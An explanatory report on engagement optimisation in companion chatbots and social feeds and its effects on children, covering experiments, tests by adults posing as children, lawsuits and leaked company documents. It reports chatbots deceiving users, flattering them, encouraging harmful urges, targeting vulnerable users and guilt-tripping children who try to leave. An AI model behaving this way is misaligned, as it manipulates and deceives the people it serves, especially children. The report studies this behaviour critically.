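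Large randomised experiments on a live companion app are rare, so these results deserve attention, but they come from a company testing its own product. The paper also looks unfinished, with an "X" in several places where a number should be. The abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in the results from a reward model alone is about 51%. The paper gives no user ages and no measure of how users felt. It shows that a company can make a chatbot harder to leave, or at least more pleasant to return to, but not that this worked on children or harmed anyone.

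Chai has since changed its methods. In Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU* (2025), a podcast interview, its founder William Beauchamp said that thirty-day tests had become too slow. He said Chai now had 5,000 users rate each new model, ranked it within about three hours, and tested 20 to 50 models a day. His figure of 1.4 million daily users makes the 2023 paper's "millions of daily users" seem inflated.

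Chai Research's *AI Post Training* describes larger-scale reinforcement learning, which trains the chatbot to write high-scoring replies more often instead of choosing among replies it has already written. The starting model has 1.6 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with GPT-J's six billion. The company still describes its goal as user retention, and reports a 30% improvement from blending several models in one conversation.

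This kind of training can produce unintended habits. VoiceRank's summary of a podcast sponsored by Chai reports a discussion of how a model trained for engagement started ending every message with a question. A second-hand summary is weak evidence, but the behaviour is easy to explain, because questions invite replies and the training rewards messages that get replies. Some companion apps also send emotional messages when users try to leave, though this could come from a persona the company wrote rather than from training.

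### A feed and a chatbot on the same evening

Suppose that nobody spoke to Mia at lunch, and she opens her phone after dinner. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Her feed has three candidate posts. The company weights a like at 1, a comment at 10, watching to the end at 2 and pressing "not interested" at −20.

| Post | Like | Comment | Watch to end | Not interested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
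| Classmates at a party Mia wasn't invited to | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 1.50 |
| A stranger's "signs your friends secretly hate you" | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 2.00 |
| The school drama club's open meeting | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.70 |

The stranger's video scores 0.20 + 0.80 + 1.60 − 0.60 = 2.00, so it goes first. The party post comes second and the drama club post third. If Mia watches the video to the end, the app will probably show her more like it. She can still skip it and scroll down two posts to the drama club.

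Later Mia tells the chatbot, Juno, that nobody talked to her today. Juno writes three possible replies, and a reward model estimates how likely Mia is to send at least two more messages after each one.

| Possible reply | Chance she keeps chatting |
|---|---|
| "That sounds horrible. Is there anyone you could sit with tomorrow?" | 0.61 |
| "I would never ignore you. Tell me everything they did." | 0.83 |
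| "I'm sorry. Get some sleep, and maybe talk to your mum in the morning." | 0.34 |

Juno sends the second reply. Nobody at the company told the chatbot to set Mia against her classmates or keep her up late. Mia can't know that it also produced a suggestion about tomorrow's lunch.

The company could also rate each reply from 0 to 1 for how well it serves a lonely child, and add that rating to the reply's existing score. If the three replies were rated 0.90, 0.30 and 0.80, their totals would be 1.51, 1.13 and 1.14, and Juno, with the same abilities as before, would ask who Mia could sit with.

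The example assumes the clingy reply would keep Mia talking longest. A real 13-year-old might find it creepy and close the app, and the reward model would learn from that too. Whether engagement training pushes a chatbot towards possessiveness depends on how children respond, which Chai's experiment did not measure.

### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

A company can also ask users for their opinion, usually with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Relying on approval can cause problems too, though it seems healthier than counting messages. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what could go wrong. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, played by other language models.

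In one setting, users described a harmful urge, such as returning to drug use, and gave a thumbs-up if the chatbot encouraged it. The model had already had safety training and responded sensibly at first, but within a few rounds of feedback it was encouraging the urges. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but hit an error that the user could not see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users disliked bad news.

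The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having 98% of the users reward good advice. The other 2% rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to tell the two groups apart, giving the majority appropriate advice and encouraging harmful behaviour in the rest. It did this even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, because other differences between the groups were enough to distinguish them.

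Attempts to fix this only partly worked. Adding safety examples to the training data made little difference, even when they made up 75% of it. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data helped more. In the booking setting, the chatbot then stopped lying but began talking users out of their trips, for example by bringing up the weather. Standard tests for over-agreement and toxic language, which did not resemble the conversations in which the model misbehaved, often showed no change.

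It is unclear how much of this would happen with real people. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, too short for anything like a relationship to develop. When they tried to optimise over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. As evidence from real people, they cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human approval taught models to persuade evaluators that some wrong answers were right. But those evaluators were judging facts and computer code, which is very different from a lonely child confiding in a character.

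A similar problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Sycophancy, or over-agreement, means telling people what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

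OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting over-agreement. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made over-agreement worse, though it had no evidence that memory generally does so.

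Before the launch, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for over-agreement and went ahead because of the users' response. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed the over-agreement on too much focus on short-term feedback.

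In this episode, people stated their preferences by pressing a button, and that signal helped make the product worse, even though stated preferences had looked like a possible corrective to engagement in the Twitter study. A thumbs-up straight after a flattering answer captures how someone feels at that moment, not whether they would endorse the answer a month later, which is much harder to put into a reward model.

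The GPT‑4o episode is also the clearest public case of a company unintentionally changing how a chatbot treats people on a huge scale. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. But the episode does not confirm the most worrying result from the simulations, because OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable users. OpenAI also gave no separate findings for children. It promised to test future models for over-agreement and to treat it as a reason to block a launch.

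### How the two kinds of influence differ

Feeds and chatbots both learn from users' reactions, but they give a company different material to work with.

| | Ranked feed | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What the company optimises | Mainly predicted reactions and viewing time | Varies, from retention at Chai to a mixture of signals at OpenAI |
| What the user discloses | Mostly behaviour, such as likes, follows and pauses | The same kinds of behaviour, plus thoughts and feelings in words |
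| Memory | A numerical profile and a history of recent activity | Past messages and notes that the character can mention |
| Voices | Many accounts | Usually one character at a time |
| Social visibility | Other people see many of the same posts and can comment | Usually nobody else sees the conversation |
| Outside audits | Test accounts, browser extensions and some published code | Mostly test accounts |

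The largest difference is probably in how much the child discloses. A feed can record that Mia watches videos about friendship problems to the end, but it can only infer why, whereas she has told Juno the reason. Beauchamp told Latent Space that he discovered the appeal of confiding in a chatbot by accident. He had built bots for news and recipes that nobody used. Then his sister made a therapist bot, and the next day about twenty people had spent an average of twenty minutes on the app. He concluded that people liked being able to say anything at 3am without being judged, and that they loved compliments.

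A chatbot can also use what it remembers more directly than a feed can. X's profile of a user is a string of numbers that helps choose among posts other people have written. A chatbot character with a saved note about a child's sick dog can ask how the dog is doing, which may feel caring and may well be helpful. The character can also use that note to link a recommendation to something the child cares about.

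Either a feed's many voices or a companion app's single voice could make it the more persuasive system. X's ranking limits how much any one account fills the feed by cutting the score of an author's second post to 62.5% of its original value and the third to about 44%. In a companion app, every message comes from the same voice. But a feed can show Mia six strangers who all say that her skin needs a special cleanser, which is closer to the group pressure that Vollmer and colleagues created with three robots.

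A private conversation also lacks some of the checks on a public post. If a popular video gives dangerous advice, other users may object in the comments, and a friend who has seen it may bring it up at school. Other people usually don't see what Juno said last night, so they can't object to it. The contrast is only partial, because feeds are personal too and parents rarely see them, and a teenager can share a screenshot of a chat.

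Researchers can audit a feed without the company's help, though it is difficult. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) simulated three pairs of TikTok users, each a child and an adult with the same interests, and collected 7,095 videos over ten days. They found no sign that TikTok was matching formal adverts to the children's interests, which EU law forbids, but promotional videos outside the law's definition of advertising closely matched those interests. Six accounts are a small sample, but other researchers can repeat the method.

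Published code gives outsiders only limited insight into how a feed ranks posts. Twitter's 2023 release left out the trained models and the data behind them for privacy reasons, so outsiders could not run the system to see why it promoted a particular tweet. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports similar complaints about a later release.

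To test a companion chatbot, testers have to pose convincingly as children for weeks. Each message they send changes the rest of the conversation, so two testers cannot simply compare results as they could compare how a feed ranked the same post. The simulations by Williams, Carroll and colleagues also suggest that a chatbot that misbehaves only with a few vulnerable users will look fine to a tester posing as a confident one. Chai was unusually open in releasing the anonymised conversations and labels behind its 2023 paper, which let outsiders study the data its reward model had learned from. Probably few users of other companion apps would want their conversations released in this way.

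### The case for worrying more about feeds

Feeds may still be the greater danger to children as a group, because they reach many more of them. TikTok alone has 169 million monthly users in the EU, according to Solarova and colleagues, while Talkie, a large companion app, had 11 million in total (Sorace, 2026, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*). Only around one in ten teenagers in the Australian and American surveys had used a named companion app. If a feed harms even a small share of its young users, they could easily outnumber all the children who use a companion app.

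Researchers have studied feeds for far longer than they have studied children who talk to large language models, so the evidence of harm from feeds is more developed. Solarova and colleagues cite internal Facebook research, made public by former employee Frances Haugen, that linked appearance-related content to worse body image and self-esteem among teenage girls. That research relied heavily on what girls said about themselves, and the strength of social media's effects on teenagers remains disputed.

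A companion app can take up a large part of someone's day even with a smaller audience than TikTok's. IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026) reports that, according to company documents, users of Talkie and its Chinese counterpart spent an average of more than 70 minutes a day on the apps. This average covers users of all ages, and some feeds may hold their users for as long.

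Chatbots are not necessarily trained to maximise engagement. OpenAI's list of reward signals includes correctness and safety, and a company that sells subscriptions has some reason to prefer short, useful conversations, since every reply costs it money. But OpenAI also looks at usage patterns when it tests a new model on a small group of users, so a version that people use more may be more likely to be released, even if it was not trained to increase use. For most companion apps, outsiders do not know which signals the company uses in training or in release decisions, and Chai's openness about retention makes it a poor guide to other companies.

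Feeds and companion chatbots are also becoming harder to compare because the products are merging. In August 2025, Character.AI added a scrollable feed where users could browse characters, videos and excerpts from other people's chats, then start talking to a character they liked. Chai offers a similar feed of characters, and treats the choice of which model answers a user as a recommendation problem. X ranks its posts with a model based on Grok, the family of language models behind its chatbot. A company that combines a feed with companion characters can use the feed to find the character a child is most likely to talk to, and a reward model to choose what that character says next.

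## How companion apps keep children talking, 2023 to 2026

A companion app company's first commercial interest is to keep children using the app. When a child stops, the company no longer earns money from that child's subscription or from showing them adverts, and it loses conversations it could have used to train its next reward model.

The goodbye is a useful moment to study because the child has just said she wants to leave, and the app can either accept that or try to keep her talking. Keeping someone talking is a modest form of influence compared with changing what they believe, and friends do it too. Evidence about how companies prolong these conversations comes mainly from adults who posed as children, chat logs that families found after something had gone wrong, and experiments on adults.

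### Notifications, declarations of love and coins

Unprompted messages are the easiest tactic to document because they leave a record in an inbox. In 2025, the American campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative had adults pose as five invented children on Character.AI. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) describes the messages these testers received after they stopped typing. "Amir", aged 14, got notifications in which an adult stepsister character said she was growing impatient. "Olivia", aged 12, got several emails after she left a conversation with an art teacher. Even a character meant for homework help messaged Amir about texting him jokes.

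At least one real child received similar emails. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that a mother, identified as H, searched her daughter's phone in 2024 because the girl was crying at night and having panic attacks. H found several emails from Character.AI urging her daughter to "jump back" in.

These emails are better evidence of a company's intentions than most of what a character writes in conversation, because someone had to build the system that sends them to children who have left. A language model can start to produce needy messages without anyone at the company wanting it to.

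Claims of need or love appear in products for much younger children too. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (January 2026) reported tests of three talking toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. When a tester asked Miko 3 whether it liked their chats as much as she did, it answered, "Not as much as I like you." Asked whether they could talk all night, it replied, "Of course." When a tester using an account for a six-year-old ignored Bondu, it sent repeated follow-up messages. In another exchange, about overuse, Bondu insisted that it was real "as your friend".

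Some characters also discourage children from confiding in other people. "Emma", another of the invented children on Character.AI, told an Eeyore character that only two friends had come to her birthday party. The character suggested that the two had come to make fun of her, which she said had never occurred to her. The America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* describes a real boy, known in court papers as J.F., whose mother had encouraged him to take up drawing but forgot to buy an electric sharpener. When he complained on Character.AI, a character suggested that his parents wanted to kill his hobbies and that this was part of a pattern of neglect.

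Teenagers often complain about their parents, and a friend who sympathises is not manipulating them. J.F.'s case is troubling because the conversation escalated from a forgotten sharpener to neglect. The example comes from a lawsuit, though, so it probably shows the conversations at their worst.

There is less evidence on streaks and gifts. A streak counts consecutive days of use and resets when the user misses one. Snapchat made streaks familiar to teenagers, but little has been publicly documented about them in companion products for children. Common Sense Media found virtual coins, gems and bonuses in some AI toys. The gifts Firmino described are virtual flowers and chocolates that the user gives to the character.

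Some toys also limit free use to 30 hours a month. This makes sense if the company wants families to renew a subscription more than it wants long conversations, because a child who is fond of the toy when the free hours run out gives her parents a reason to pay.

### What happens when a user says goodbye

The best evidence on retention tactics comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found that nearly a quarter of real users on three apps did so before leaving.

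The researchers then collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six apps. They staged the conversations instead of using those of real users. After four short exchanges with a chatbot, they sent a prepared line such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people judged whether the reply was manipulative.

| App | Replies judged manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
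| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing, would lower it to about 31%. De Freitas told The Harvard Gazette (*I exist solely for you, remember?*, 2025) that the number was much larger than the team had expected.

The replies classed as manipulative varied widely. About a third suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which an ordinary friend might say. About a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and these guilt-inducing replies came after roughly 8% of all farewells in the five apps. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the chatbot described holding the user back or refused permission to go.

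Chai's low score is surprising because the company openly trained its chatbots to retain users. Perhaps clinging to users who say goodbye drives some of them away. But the comparison between apps is rough, because the apps offer different characters and the researchers reached Chai through an automated connection.

To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults, with an average age of 42, talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie. Each person then sent a farewell, received one of six replies at random, and could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a farewell exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table's last column comes from this second group.

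| Jessie's reply | Extra messages | Extra seconds | Intention to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Complaining that the user had not answered | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Wanting to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

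Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than a plain goodbye. The promise of "one more thing" worked best, and it produced the widely repeated claim that manipulation increases messages up to 14-fold. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone wrote anything after a plain goodbye. The best tactic added about three messages and 82 seconds. Some of this effect is almost automatic, since the polite answer to "I want to say one more thing" is to ask what it is.

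People who kept talking were often still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that in about 75% the participant repeated that they were going, while 43% answered politely. Some were angry, and about a third of those whom Jessie "grabbed" reacted negatively, with replies such as "Are you threatening me?" Anger explained some of the extra messages but none of the extra time, which suggests that angry people sent a quick protest and left.

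The final column may matter more to a company than the others. Guilt and force made people want to quit the app, but curiosity did not, even though it kept them talking longest. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at noticing this kind of manipulation. A company that tested farewells on its users and kept the most effective ones could end up with the tactic people notice least, even if no one there chose to deceive them.

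In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, the "one more thing" reply made people more curious but did not make them expect to enjoy the conversation more. The reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. Neither group had a real relationship with Jessie, so the comparison does not test the effect of months of familiarity.

Nobody under 18 took part in these experiments, and the effect on children could be stronger or weaker than on adults. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a summary of the research for a Harvard webinar, reported that curiosity is less likely to keep people chatting when they sense an intention to manipulate them. Children find hidden persuasion harder to spot, so they may be less protected. But a 13-year-old may also feel less obliged than an adult to answer a chatbot out of politeness.

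Guilt may be a bigger problem for children who are already attached to a chatbot. It explained none of the extra time adults spent with Jessie, unsurprisingly, since they had met her only 15 minutes earlier. After two months with Juno, Mia may feel guilty when she reads that Juno exists only for her. No experiment has tested this, and a researcher could hardly justify making a child attached to a chatbot to find out.

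### Adults posing as children

The Character.AI tests come closer to a child's experience, but their numbers need careful reading. ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative invented five children aged 12 to 15, with interests and worries based partly on those of real children. "Emma" was autistic, depressed and often lonely. "Amir" had moved to a new state and was struggling to make friends. The researchers chose ten popular characters for each child, talked to each of the 50 for 15 minutes and stated the child's age early in each conversation.

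The researchers kept 26 of the 50 characters for longer conversations of 30 to 60 minutes, choosing those that offered ideas, followed the child's interests and asked questions. In about 50 hours altogether, they counted 669 harmful replies. They classed 173 of these, or roughly one every 17 minutes, as emotional manipulation and addiction, which included claims to be human and support for keeping secrets from parents. The largest category, with 296 replies, was grooming and sexual exploitation.

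The selection probably raised the count, since a character that only repeats the child's words has less chance to manipulate anyone. The testers also led some of the conversations. Amir told a Gwen Stacy character that he didn't need the children at school because he had her, and that his parents and school were getting in the way. Gwen first suggested negotiating with his parents. When Amir then proposed sneaking his phone into school, she called it a great idea and explained how to hide the phone.

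This is still a bad result. A lonely 14-year-old could easily write the same messages, and a product for teenagers should not help him deceive his school. But the test only shows how the product responds to such messages, not how often teenagers send them.

Researchers would need a representative sample of children's conversations to know how often children receive such replies. Children in the Australian survey reported whether a chatbot had tried to control them, but their answers are only indirect evidence because they depend on what children notice and what they mean by control.

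Tests that deliberately provoke a chatbot can also miss problems. The researchers used new accounts and short conversations, so they could not see what a character might write after two months of saved notes. They noticed that all the adult testers, who were hired to expose the app, felt some compulsion to keep talking longer than they had intended. This is striking given the testers' role, but it is weak evidence because they knew what they were looking for.

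Common Sense Media tested AI toys with accounts set to ages 6 to 13, using both prepared questions and free conversation. Its researchers rated 27% of the toys' outputs inappropriate for children. That figure includes risky advice, drugs and poor boundaries as well as expressions of attachment, so it does not measure how often the toys tried to keep a child talking. In the organisation's poll of parents, only 4% of those whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate.

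Common Sense Media concludes that the true rate is much higher than parents report, but the two percentages measure different things. One is a share of outputs, many of them answers to deliberately difficult questions. The other is a share of families, and a toy could say hundreds of harmless things to a child for each one that alarms a parent. Parents also miss a lot, and a third of those whose children used AI toys were unsure whether the toy had said anything inappropriate. In *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), Common Sense Media's Torney told the US Senate that about seven in ten teenagers used AI chatbots but only 37% of their parents knew.

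### What two families alleged

The lawsuits involve real children who talked to chatbots for months, a situation no test has covered. But they involve children who died, so they are not evidence about the typical user. Lawyers for each side also choose which messages to quote.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14. Garcia alleged that he had started using the app in spring 2023 and gradually withdrew from ordinary life as he became attached to its characters, especially one based on *Game of Thrones*. According to her complaint, characters told him they loved him, engaged him in sexual role-play and presented themselves as real people, including a therapist. She argued that the company had designed the app to create this kind of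 dependence.

Character Technologies expressed sorrow over the death and pointed to new safety features, but denied liability. It argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. Google said it had not built or managed the app. In May 2025, the judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the output as speech. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The case therefore ended without a finding on whether the app had caused Sewell's death.

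*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using it for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it about suicidal thoughts by November. He died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT at first encouraged him to think positively, but began giving him dangerous information in January 2025. They also allege that it distanced him from his family, telling him that his brother had seen only the side of Adam that Adam chose to show and discouraging him from confiding in his mother.

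OpenAI called Adam's death devastating and denied responsibility. In its November 2025 court response, it argued that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had got around its safeguards by saying his questions were about a fictional character, and that his use broke its terms. It said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. It also cited messages in which he said he had reached out to people around him and been ignored.

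Both sets of messages could be genuine. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still discourage a boy from talking to his mother. The court would have to decide whether those conversations contributed to his death, which is much harder to establish than what ChatGPT wrote.

The case has moved slowly. At the end of January, a judge ordered 13 lawsuits, including the Raines', to proceed together in San Francisco (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In August, the court approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The Raines' claims remain unproven.

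Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, links the coordinated cases to GPT-4o in its *Case Update*. OpenAI rolled back an update to that model because it made the model agree with users too readily. The rollback does not settle the Raines' case, since OpenAI released the update two weeks after Adam died. If the model was too agreeable in his conversations, that came from earlier versions.

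More families have sued since, and in October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three further lawsuits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law expects its new cases to join the San Francisco proceedings, and that eight states filed their own suits the same week.

### What companies knew and intended

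Chat logs record what a chatbot wrote to a child, but not whether anyone at the company wanted it to write that. Internal documents are better evidence of what people there wanted, and most of those made public so far come from Meta.

In August 2025, Reuters published details of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which ran to more than 200 pages. The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, though they prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was real, removed the passages allowing such conversations after Reuters asked about them, and said the passages were mistakes and contradicted its policies.

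The document shows that staff had considered examples of such conversations and written down that they were acceptable, so the conversations were not only unpredictable behaviour by a language model. It is much weaker evidence about motive. Romantic talk might well keep some teenagers chatting, but the published passages set limits on what a chatbot could write and gave no targets for how long users should keep talking.

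In July 2025, Business Insider reported on a different set of leaked documents, the guidelines for contractors who were helping Meta train chatbots to contact users first. These are clearer about motive, listing improved re-engagement and retention as one purpose of the project. Meta said a chatbot would follow up only with someone who had sent it at least five messages in the previous two weeks, and would stop if that person did not respond. The project covered users generally, so this is evidence of a retention strategy but not of a plan aimed at children.

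Emails that became public in January 2026, through New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, show that in early 2024 the company's child-safety staff also opposed romantic chatbots that portrayed under-18s. Reuters reported that another employee described pushing for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but said the AI team's leaders refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Meta accused the state of selecting documents to give a misleading picture.

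Campaigners go further and say Zuckerberg wanted looser safeguards because he feared losing another market. In Meridian Magazine's *Parents Group Issues Urgent Warning as WSJ Report Reveals Meta's AI Chatbots*, Shelby Knox of ParentsTogether Action cites a Wall Street Journal report that he regretted having "missed out on Snapchat and TikTok". Knox is relaying a newspaper's account of a private remark, so this evidence deserves less weight than the emails.

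The public evidence on OpenAI is more about what the company knew than what it intended. The Raines allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages about self-harm and that the company did nothing. Even if the system flagged them, that does not establish that any employee saw the warnings.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. An hour-long test with a new account would probably miss such a failure. Two months later, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week, or some 1.2 million people of all ages, showed signs of an emotional attachment to ChatGPT that could come at the expense of their wellbeing or their relationships with other people.

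## What weeks of conversation do to trust and attachment, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's estimate covers people who already seemed attached to ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether the conversations created the attachment or whether people who were already lonely talked to ChatGPT more. Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities with randomised trials and surveys that follow the same people for months, mostly with adults rather than children.

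### How closeness might build

Most explanations of attachment to chatbots describe a cycle. Mia tells Juno about her lonely lunch and gets a reply that fits what she said. When Juno asks the next evening whether lunch went better, Mia feels that it knows her. She tells it something more private, which gives the chatbot more personal detail to use in its next reply.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, identify three features that could make a relationship with a chatbot feel mutual: the chatbot responds to what the user has just said, refers to a shared past, and seems to be a particular someone.

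In *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources and proposed a similar path from human-like wording to disclosure, attachment and sometimes reliance. Experiments have tested parts of this path by varying how warmly a chatbot writes, what people talk about and whether the chatbot remembers them. None of the experiments below follows children along the whole path.

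### What children thought of two transcripts

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested whether a relational style makes a chatbot more appealing to children. They recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Everyone read two short conversations in random order. In both, a student was upset that classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encouraged the student to raise it with the group.

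The relational chatbot said that it cared and was always there to listen. The other, which the researchers call transparent, mentioned that AI has no feelings and talked about what many students experience. The children read the transcripts, without chatting with either chatbot, and rated each one from 1 to 5.

| Children's rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
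| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

Relational style clearly affected how close the chatbot seemed, but the evidence that it affected trust is weaker. The difference in trust was the smallest of the five and depends on a single question about whether the child could trust the chatbot. The researchers repeated their analysis while accounting for children's use of AI and any mental health diagnoses, and they list closeness, likeability and human-likeness as results that held up, but not trust.

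Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in helpfulness between the two styles in their model, and they conclude that children found both similarly helpful. That conclusion is questionable because the difference in helpfulness was larger than the difference in trust. The children may simply have liked everything about the warmer chatbot more.

When asked which chatbot they would rather use, 67% of the children chose the relational one, 14% chose the transparent one and 19% liked both equally. Parents choosing for their child were more cautious, but 53% still preferred the relational one. These percentages leave out 27 children who did not want to chat with either.

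Children who preferred the relational chatbot had poorer family relationships, according to their parents, than those who preferred the transparent one. These children also reported more anxiety and stress, although the result for stress weakened when the researchers accounted for other factors. Their friendships were poorer than those of children who liked both chatbots equally. The researchers found no clear link between chatbot preference and depression.

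Most children preferred the relational chatbot, including many with ordinary levels of anxiety. Children who preferred it averaged 51 on an anxiety scale set so that the average child scores 50. The 35 or so children who preferred the transparent chatbot were the unusual group. They were calmer, averaging 45. The difference between the groups therefore doesn't show that relational chatbots attract troubled children.

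Two features of the experiment make its results less certain. The fictional student's messages differed between the two transcripts, as well as the chatbot's. The student called the day "awful" in one and said it "wasn't good" in the other, and thanked only the relational chatbot, so children may have responded partly to a student who seemed comforted. The sample was also unusual because 58% of the children had used a companion app, compared with around one in ten in the Australian and Pew surveys.

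Kim and colleagues cite related work by van Straten and colleagues, which found that children trusted a robot less and felt less close to it when it acknowledged being a machine without human psychological capacities. Together, the two lines of research make it likely that a company can change how close children feel to a chatbot by rewriting its persona, but they provide little evidence about what happens after the first impression.

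### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

The most informative experiment on repeated conversations involved adults. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 people in the UK talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, using a steering vector. This is a set of numbers that represents a trait inside a language model, and adding it to the model's internal activity makes the trait stronger:

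steered activity = normal activity + (λ × steering vector)

When λ was +1, the chatbot joked, claimed to have emotions and experiences, and showed strong interest in the user. At 0 it behaved as usual, and at −1 it was cold and formal. Unlike a written persona, this setting is hard for a user to override by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five settings, to talk about either personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and to a chatbot that did or did not remember earlier conversations. The table shows differences on scales from 0 to 100.

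| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding | Emotional topics compared with political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Felt understood and connected | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Wanted AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Relied on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Felt comfortable disclosing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |

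The chatbot's manner had more effect on how people saw it, while the topic had more effect on how much they relied on it and confided in it. In the first week, people discussing emotional topics felt 4 points more comfortable disclosing things than those discussing politics, and by the fourth week the difference had grown to 9 points. This fits the proposed cycle, in which confiding leads to more confiding. The results also suggest that a fairly plain general-purpose chatbot could encourage reliance if a child regularly took personal problems to it.

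Memory mattered much less than the proposed cycle suggests. People easily noticed whether the chatbot remembered them, but memory had no effect on most outcomes and made the chatbot seem only 3 points more like a friend. Even without memory, people thought the relationship-seeking versions knew them better than the colder ones did, so some of the impression of being remembered apparently came from a warm manner. Memory might matter more after six months, when the chatbot has more to remember.

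#### Liking it less and missing it more

At first, people found the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the relationship-avoiding ones more. People in every group felt less understood as the month went on, and the decline was faster with the relationship-seeking chatbots.

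Yet people became sadder about conversations ending, especially with a relationship-seeking chatbot. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can want something more while enjoying it less. A more ordinary explanation for some of the increase is that many people feel a little sad when any month-long routine ends. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access.

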